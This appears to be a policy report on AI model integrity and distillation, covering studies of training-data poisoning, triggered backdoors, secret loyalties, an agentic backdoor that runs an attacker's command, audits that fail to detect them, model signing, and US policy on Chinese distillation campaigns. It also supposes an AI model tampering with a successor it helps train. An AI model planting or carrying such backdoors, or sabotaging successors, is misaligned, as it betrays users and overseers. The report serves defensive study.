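| Sabotage | Works less well or costs more to run | Shown in small models |
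| Political bias | Favours one side whenever a subject comes up | Feasible today, according to Banerjee and Aarne |
| Backdoor | Misbehaves only when a trigger appears | Many experiments and one reported real case |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Favours one person in particular circumstances | Shown in models of up to 32 billion parameters |
| General secret loyalty | Looks for ways to help the attacker in any situation | Conjecture |

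Sabotage and bias are the easiest to notice because they affect ordinary use. Benchmarks reveal lost ability, and evaluators can find a bias by asking many politically sensitive questions. Removing the bias is harder, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. The damage from sabotage varies. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, a 2026 paper, measured how gibberish in the training data affects a model's handling of clean text. It found that a model's sensitivity to the gibberish depended on its size and on how far training had progressed.

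In the real case, from 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it in a way that let users bypass its safeguards. The attack did not make the model act against its users. Banerjee and Aarne's source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

A model with a general secret loyalty would not need a trigger. It would understand its situation, look for chances to help the attacker and hide what it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency for this but might soon have them.

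In a more limited experiment, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) trained three open models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. The models did so in about 70% of suitable conversations, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians. This is still far from scheming, because the researchers chose both the circumstances and the behaviour. The loyalty was also harder to instil than an ordinary backdoor. Its training set contained about 60,000 conversations, while the backdoor took fewer than 1,000 examples under matched conditions.

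### Poisoning the data or changing the model

An attacker can poison training data without breaking into anything, because developers collect much of their pre-training text from the public web. The attacker posts harmful documents and hopes they get past the developer's filters, which Banerjee and Aarne call a "spray and pray" operation. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. User feedback is an exception, because a coordinated group could prompt a chatbot into giving bad answers and rate them highly, hoping the developer would train on the ratings.

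An attacker needs write access, or permission to alter files as well as read them, to change the finished model. Crude changes, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, leave clear traces that a developer can find by comparing the model with saved checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned version elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. An attacker could also leave the weights alone and change the system prompt, perhaps through a flaw in the serving software. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives with every conversation.

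Upload limits do not prevent a swap, because the attacker is moving data in rather than out. The change can also be small. Lamerton and Roger, for example, instilled a loyalty in a model by training only small adapters.

Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers, ahead of insiders and terrorists. They also count AI systems as possible attackers, since a model could tamper with a successor it helps train. They largely discount criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or stealing the weights.

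### How little poison is enough?

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

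The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

A backdoor that produces gibberish is simple and does little harm. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Banerjee and Aarne think the finding suggests that a few samples can poison models "of any size", but Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch.

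*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later tested a much more dangerous backdoor on smaller models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers poisoned the models' pre-training, then used clean data to train each one as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloaded a program from an attacker's website and ran it. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. The most effective poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose, as a manual might, that the trigger called for the command.

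When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pre-training data, the backdoor survived all the clean training. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted a success if it ran the command at least once. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% of requests for the largest model.

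But 0.1% of the text is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents, which together contain roughly as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. The rare-string trigger worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. They did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents. Neither study therefore shows that a few hundred documents can plant a dangerous backdoor in a finished agent. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack succeeded more often on larger models, but they could not afford to test this.

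Filters make poisoning harder but not impossible. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents and 250 must get through, the attacker has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that these would make up only 0.00029% of a 100-trillion-token training set.

### Why testing rarely finds a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally until a prompt contains its trigger, and testers don't know what the trigger is. If one test prompt in a million contains it, a developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never setting it off (0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal the backdoor either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for the clean version, and none of their models ran the malicious command on a standard set of harmless requests.

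Auditors who look for a hidden loyalty may do little better. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, such as questioning the model directly or writing the start of its answer for it. All five failed every time when the auditors knew only that models can have secret loyalties, and also when they knew which circumstances would activate this one. Once they knew which politician the model favoured, direct questioning worked in 10 to 17% of attempts on the three main models.

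Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data. They asked another AI model to rate how worrying each of 100 random conversations was, and it picked out poisoned ones even when only 3% of the data was poisoned. But its precision fell as the poison became rarer, and the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues were about 20,000 times rarer. Other poison is built to pass such checks. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack, Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples an AI judge failed to filter out even when it knew exactly how the attack worked.

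Inspecting a model's internal calculations can often reveal backdoors that behavioural tests miss. This requires access to the weights, so customers of a closed-weight model have to rely on the developer to do it.

### What signatures, logs and provenance can prove

A cryptographic signature can show whether anyone has changed a file since a particular person or company signed it. The developer lists the hashes of the model's files in a manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. The user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

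Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released a free tool for signing models, which Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. NVIDIA signs every model version it publishes in its own catalogue. Some signing systems also record signatures in a transparency log, which *Sentry* (2025) describes as part of verification. Such a log can help developers notice if an intruder has stolen their key and signed something in their name.

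A valid signature does not show that the model was sound when the developer signed it. Google (2025) makes its account of signing conditional: "Assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". A model that learned a backdoor from poisoned web pages would still receive a valid signature.

Signing also has practical gaps:

- **Unsigned files.** *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's request. Signing only the weights does not stop it, but signing and checking the entire release does.
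- **Converted copies.** A signature, like a published hash, does not cover a compressed or converted version, a problem that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the "verifiability gap".
- **Unchecked signatures.** *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that publishers do sign models, but that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.
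- **Constant changes.** Weights change throughout training, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Every later modification requires new hashes and a new signature, which is slow for models larger than a terabyte, a problem that *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) tries to solve by computing the hashes on the AI chips themselves.

Banerjee and Aarne want companies to keep checking the model while it is in use, ideally through dedicated hardware. Without that hardware, an attacker who controls the server could make it report the expected hash while running a different model.

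Tamper-proof logs can prove that nobody has rewritten the record of who changed a dataset or approved a model for release, but not that the record includes every change or that the approved changes were harmless. Provenance records show where training data came from and what the developer did to it. They help investigators trace poisoned data after discovering it, but they would not flag a poisoned page on a genuine website, because its recorded origin would be accurate. The signing format does not yet cover provenance records, though OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the format, lists training-data sources among the details it hopes to add.

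### Does integrity get too little attention?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies already have strong commercial reasons to prevent outages, and that RAND has at least mapped the threat of theft. Integrity, or protection from tampering, has no equivalent framework of threats, protection levels and defences. RAND left it out of its reports on both model weights and research know-how. In his June 2026 order on AI security (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), President Trump promises to protect intellectual property from theft and to find software flaws, but does not mention poisoning or tampering with models.

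The claim is too strong for research, where poisoning is widely studied. The 250-document study alone involved Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and the US intelligence research agency IARPA has run TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors. Federal agencies have also addressed the subject. The National Security Agency and its partners issued guidance on securing training data before Banerjee and Aarne published, according to HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*, and the annual defence act contains terms on tampering. RAND's 2026 design for secure inference centres also covers integrity. Banerjee and Aarne's claim is better supported for detailed standards for frontier developers, which remain scarce. Past incidents are little help in deciding which threat deserves more attention, because Banerjee and Aarne's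 only real case of poisoning involved an open-weight model and nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of closed frontier weights.

### Four recommendations and the federal response

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government:

- run exercises in which intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private specialists try to poison models
- write voluntary standards that cover integrity as well as secrecy, at three levels based on RAND's SL3 to SL5
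- set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies share information about threats, including attacks on models
- fund research programmes on detecting subversion, securing infrastructure and safely using models that may be compromised

Progress has been most visible in standards. NIST, the federal standards institute, is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The work explicitly addresses the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems, as well as components such as training data and weights. In January, NIST (2026) said it planned a separate volume for AI developers and expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

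The existing body whose work is closest to the proposed exercises is TRAINS, a federal taskforce that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's purpose is to test models' national-security capabilities and risks, which is different from testing whether an attacker could corrupt them.

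The White House had already called for an information-sharing centre in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Banerjee and Aarne object that the plan focuses on infrastructure operators that use AI rather than the companies that develop it. The centre was still in development in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July the government unveiled a different body, Gold Eagle, which CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes as a way to use AI to find and fix software flaws.

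Banerjee and Aarne also want legal protection for developers that share details of attacks on models, because sharing them with competitors could breach antitrust law. The Department of Homeland Security's new council for sharing information about threats to critical infrastructure lacks the liability protection that its predecessor offered members, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out.

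## Is copying a model through its answers the same as theft?

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a competitor imitate a closed-weight model without obtaining its weights. It yields less than stealing the weights would, and many uses of it are lawful. But since early 2026 the US government and several AI companies have accused Chinese developers of using fake accounts to distill American models on a huge scale, and US officials often call this theft.

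### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that answers the teacher and the model in training the student. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The distiller writes prompts that call for the abilities it wants, such as fixing faults in software.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for example code that fails a test.
4. It trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers.

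The last step works like pre-training, with the teacher's answers in place of text from the web. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the error is

*L* = −Σₜ log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *P* is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer. Lowering *L* makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher did.

A distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades as rewards in further training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the teacher's explanations for its grades are valuable too, because they show how it recognises errors.

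The most useful material for copying a model is often the reasoning it writes out before answering, which developers may hide or summarise. According to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. A student model trained only on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

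Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller models that anyone can download, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distill its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3. The accusations against Chinese companies therefore concern how they got the answers and what they used them for.

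### What the imitator gets, and why locks don't help

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, even ones that nobody thought to ask about. A distiller, who trains another model on the original's answers, gets an imperfect version of the skills they asked for, and needs a reasonably good model to start with and the chips to train it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a campaign improved a model, and that the benefit probably depends on the skill being copied and the distiller's competence.

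Distillation has an advantage over stealing the weights because the student model has its own architecture and weights. Its developer can publish, sell and keep improving it without holding a file that proves where it came from. The student also doesn't necessarily inherit the teacher's safeguards, because a distiller can leave refusals out of the training data.

The defences that protect weights do little against distillation, because the distiller doesn't break in. If each of 16 million answers is 1,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token, they total 64 gigabytes. A service that sends out a terabyte a day produces that much in about an hour and a half, so an upload limit low enough to block it would also block normal use. Checking the answers for hidden data wouldn't help either, because they are the answers the model is meant to give.

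A company has to look at the accounts instead, and distillers work hard to make them look ordinary. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese developers buy it from resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. A single request can look harmless, and the pattern appears only across thousands of similar requests from many accounts.

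### The disclosures of February 2026

Three American developers reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models and had sent their requests through third parties to disguise them, according to Just Security. Google described a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

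Anthropic gave the most detail, saying that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and use of software tools |
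| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents and use of software tools |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. The accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a keen programmer could easily reach. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic discovered its campaign. It redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

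Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders must take its attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the findings to argue for restrictions on chip sales to China. However, it said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms, and a US government advisory later made similar accusations.

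### What the September advisory documents and what it infers

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published advisory AA26-251A. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

The advisory is most specific about targets and methods. Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises accusations that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, that StepFun spread its requests over a pool of employees'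 accounts, and that MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product. Several of the methods are meant to hide who is sending the requests, such as buying access from grey-market resellers known as transfer stations and automatically removing identifying data from requests.

The agencies say in the advisory that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". Both of these larger claims are inferences, and SecureWorld points out that the advisory presents no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

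The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. This is plausible, but the list of models that DeepSeek targeted does little to support it. Most of them, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024, so their answers can only have helped later versions. Of the models listed, mainly the GPT-4 variants were available early enough to have affected the original V3.

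The agencies recommend that developers improve detection, change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information about campaigns with one another and with cloud companies. The second is the most contentious. A developer would give suspects subtly worse answers without telling them, because a distiller who knew would switch to another account. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an honest customer under suspicion would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

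Such mistakes could be common even with a good detector. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and the detector catches every distiller but also flags 0.1% of honest accounts. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 1,000 distillers and 999 honest customers.

### How China and the companies replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment in September. DeepSeek had earlier said that V3 learned from naturally occurring web pages and that the company had not intentionally used synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. V3 could still have learned from OpenAI's output unintentionally, because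 the web contains many answers that people have copied from ChatGPT. DeepSeek's statement does not address the later accusations about fake accounts.

The Chinese government has replied more often. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander" in April. In July, after reports that US officials were considering sanctions, the commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemony" and a double standard. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that leading Chinese models came out at around the same time as American ones, and that many US companies distill Chinese models themselves. The second point is weaker than it sounds because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and nobody needs a fake account to get answers from those models.

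### What the White House memorandum promises

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that was the first formal statement of US policy on distillation. The memorandum is about the misuse of a service that is open to customers, and it does not accuse anyone of stealing weights. The passage quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information". A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Some coverage misdescribed the memorandum, including the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), which reported Kratsios as saying that foreign entities were "cracking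 into" American networks.

Kratsios promised that the government would tell AI companies what it knows about campaigns, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum is a policy statement, not a binding rule, and it came with no sanctions, as The Next Web reported at the time. The State Department then told its diplomats to warn other governments about distilled Chinese models and sent a formal protest to Beijing.

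Antitrust law also hinders coordination here. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues that sharing narrow security information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will hold it back until the government confirms this. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave a similar assurance for ordinary cybersecurity information in 2014.

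### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress is considering stronger measures. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would require $35 million in spending by 2031. The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. Congress could do so by attaching it to the annual defence bill.

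As introduced, the bill would have the State Department determine within 180 days which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and publish their names. The president could then choose to freeze their US assets. A committee of federal agencies would also vote on whether to put attackers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which companies may not export certain goods without a licence.

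Despite its title, the bill would do little about stolen weights. Its opening section mentions the unauthorised acquisition of weights, but its definition of an attack covers only "querying" a model in a way that gets around access controls, uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms of service that forbid training other models on the answers. A hacker who copied a weight file without querying the model would not clearly fit this definition.

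The Entity List provision is also oddly limited, because the vote would cover only attacks that took place after the State Department finished its assessment, and the vote's deadline is 30 days after the assessment's. The campaigns that prompted the bill would therefore not count towards the vote, though the president could still impose sanctions for them.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in principle but finds its definition too broad because it relies heavily on terms of service, which companies write and can change. A foreign start-up that used its own name, paid its bills and trained a small model on the answers it bought could count as an attacker if the terms forbade such training.

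A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. It would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

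### Is it theft?

One objection to calling distillation theft is that the company sent the distiller the answers, usually for money. The distiller lied about who it was and broke the conditions of sale, which is closer to fraud or breach of contract than to burglary. The most common objection, that the owner still has the model, is weaker, because the owner also keeps the original when someone steals the weights by copying them.

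Intellectual property law fits distillation poorly. The Institute for Law & AI explains that copyright protects AI output only if a human contributed enough to it, and that training on a model's answers does not by itself copy a patented method. A trade-secret claim is harder to make because distillers usually rely on information the model gives its users. Linwei Ding, by contrast, took internal Google files. A company would probably have a stronger trade-secret claim if a distiller used a jailbreak to extract hidden reasoning, since the company had tried to keep that reasoning secret.

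Just Security suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, may apply more directly than trade-secret law, because the distillers used false credentials to get past access restrictions. But US courts could seldom reach defendants in China under either law, so supporters of government action mostly favour sanctions, which do not require a criminal conviction.

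Many people also find the complaint hypocritical. American developers trained their models on text from the web, often without permission, and face many copyright lawsuits over it. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's February post by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the distillers evaded restrictions with thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can sue American companies in American courts, and that the government's security interest does not depend on those companies' innocence. These are good reasons for the government to act, but they don't settle whether training on someone else's output without permission is theft. A company that calls such use of its model's output theft will find it harder to defend its own training on books as fair use.

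### Would sanctions deter distillers?

As of mid-October, the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Just Security recommends that the government first list the companies responsible, then restrict their access to American cloud computing and penalise the executives and resellers involved. It would block all dealings with the companies only if they kept distilling models. Each measure would come with conditions for lifting it. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, on which the United States depends.

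There is already some evidence about the first step. The Commerce Department put Zhipu, now known as Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. If the September advisory is right, Z.AI was still distilling American models on a large scale in 2026, so the listing did not prevent it. But the listing was not a punishment for distillation, so stopping would not have got the company off the list.

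Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the White House's plans will work any better than the similar measures it used during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren thinks the technology is too valuable for Chinese developers to give up, and would prefer tighter chip controls, which the memorandum does not mention. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, also recommends policy that connects distillation to chip exports, and specific ways of holding distillers accountable.

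The companies' own defences may matter more. In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%. New accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation, which had been one way to get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. A detection system blocks attempts to extract that reasoning, and Anthropic charges for the blocked requests. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

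These measures are expensive because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic, and some honest developers had to rewrite their software. Distillers can also switch to a competitor's less protected model, so a company that acts alone loses revenue and may only move the distillation elsewhere. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has nevertheless suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to step in, according to Zhou.

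### How far does Chinese progress depend on it?

The agencies say distillation is the core of the six companies' strategy. Anthropic says their rapid advances depend on it "in significant part". In testimony to the Senate in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft, because Chinese scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". She also worried that too much focus on distillation could draw resources away from countering other threats, such as hacking and insiders.

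The published numbers are not enough to determine how much distillation contributes to a company's models. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 150 million tokens, a tiny amount next to the trillions used in pre-training. But post-training uses far less data, and a few excellent examples can make a large difference at that stage. The count also includes only the exchanges Anthropic detected on its own service. Just Security, which strongly favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company.

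Chips are also a limit. Uren reports that DeepSeek's V4 model came out late because the company first tried and failed to train it on Chinese chips. Answers from Claude cannot make up for a shortage of computing power, because a distiller needs chips to turn those answers into a better model.

The new defences may provide better evidence of how much the six companies depend on distillation. Kratsios argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation is the core of the six companies' work and other American developers match Anthropic's reported reduction, the companies' next models should fall further behind. If those models keep pace, either the agencies overestimated how much the companies depend on answers from American models, or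 the companies found another way to get them.

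## What has the White House asked of AI companies?

In 2023 the White House asked AI companies to protect their model weights, and then required the largest developers to report how they did it. That requirement ended in January 2025. The main documents since then refer to "AI innovations" or "intellectual property" instead of weights, and none sets a security standard for companies.

| Document | What it covers | What companies must or may do | Force |
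|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Proprietary and unreleased weights, by name | Limit access, watch for insiders, store weights securely | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Weights, by name | Report who holds the weights and how they protect them | Binding until January 2025 |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Weights, by name | Nothing | Binding on agencies |
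| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "AI innovations" | Work with agencies on security | Recommendations to agencies |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | "Intellectual property" | Give the government early access to certain models | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies |
| White House accord, September 2026 | What models can do and how they behave | Monitor their models and hire auditors | Voluntary |

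### A pledge and a reporting duty

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders to protect the weights of proprietary and unreleased models. The companies agreed to limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a programme for detecting insider threats, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. Eight more companies, including NVIDIA, joined in September. The measures resemble some that RAND called urgent a year later, but the commitments set no level of protection and gave the government no way to check that companies complied.

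Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made part of this a legal duty. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the Commerce Department. They had to disclose who owned and possessed the weights, and which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to report how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, so the duty covered tampering as well as theft.

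The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A common rule of thumb for the training computation *C* is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses a trillion parameters for every token would reach 10²⁶ after about 17 trillion tokens. Kimi K3, which uses only 104 billion at a time, would need about 160 trillion. A threshold of this kind can therefore miss a capable model with an efficient design. Biden meant it as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined a better one.

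The reporting requirement gave the government a way to learn which companies were poorly defended, but it did not itself make weights safer, since a company could comply by accurately describing poor defences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and his administration later wrote that it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

Companies are now asked to volunteer some of the information they once had to report. Around the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, though a letter from one member of Congress cannot compel an answer. According to CFi.CN's *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (2026), Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by hostile actors to obtain their weights, and for details of their current defences.

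In October 2024 Biden also issued a national security memorandum on AI, which assigned tasks to the government rather than to companies. It made it federal policy to protect the American AI industry's intellectual property and infrastructure from foreign spies, and directed intelligence officials to review whether they were paying enough attention to such threats. The memorandum classed weights as "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider who obtained it to recreate or use a model's abilities. The committee that reviews foreign investments in US companies was to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to such information.

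### The AI Action Plan

In the first half of 2025, while the Trump administration was still drafting its AI policy, The Cipher Brief published *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article. It argues that the greatest danger is the theft of models that companies use internally and have not released, because these are the most advanced. It recommends that the government take a more active role by finding out what those models can do, warning developers about foreign operations against them, publishing guidance on securing them, and designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector with a federal agency responsible for it.

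The plan that followed in July was less specific. Its text, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains one recommendation about developers' own security. Defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies, together with CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, should help leading developers "actively protect AI innovations from security risks", including hackers and insiders. The recommendation has no deadline and does not define "AI innovations". The plan does mention weights in its passage on open models, which describes access to weights as essential for academic research.

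The administration was much more demanding about computers that run models for the government. Data centres that handle military and intelligence work "must be resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is roughly what RAND means by SL5, and the plan calls for new technical standards for them. It also calls for data centres and their energy and telecommunications systems to be free of equipment and software from foreign adversaries, and for AI systems in safety-critical uses to detect attacks such as data poisoning. These passages, which concern deployment and tampering, are more concrete than the one on protecting companies' innovations.

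Where progress on these recommendations is visible, it has been slow, as with the information-sharing centre and NIST's security controls for AI. RAND's August 2026 design for secure inference centres suits the kind of facility the plan describes, but it is a research organisation's proposal, not a federal standard.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its stated aims are to cultivate advanced AI, harden government and private computer systems, and protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries".

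Most of the order deals with the danger that AI will help hackers. Agencies had 30 days to make the defence of federal systems a priority, and the Treasury had the same time to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches. The section on frontier models gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold.
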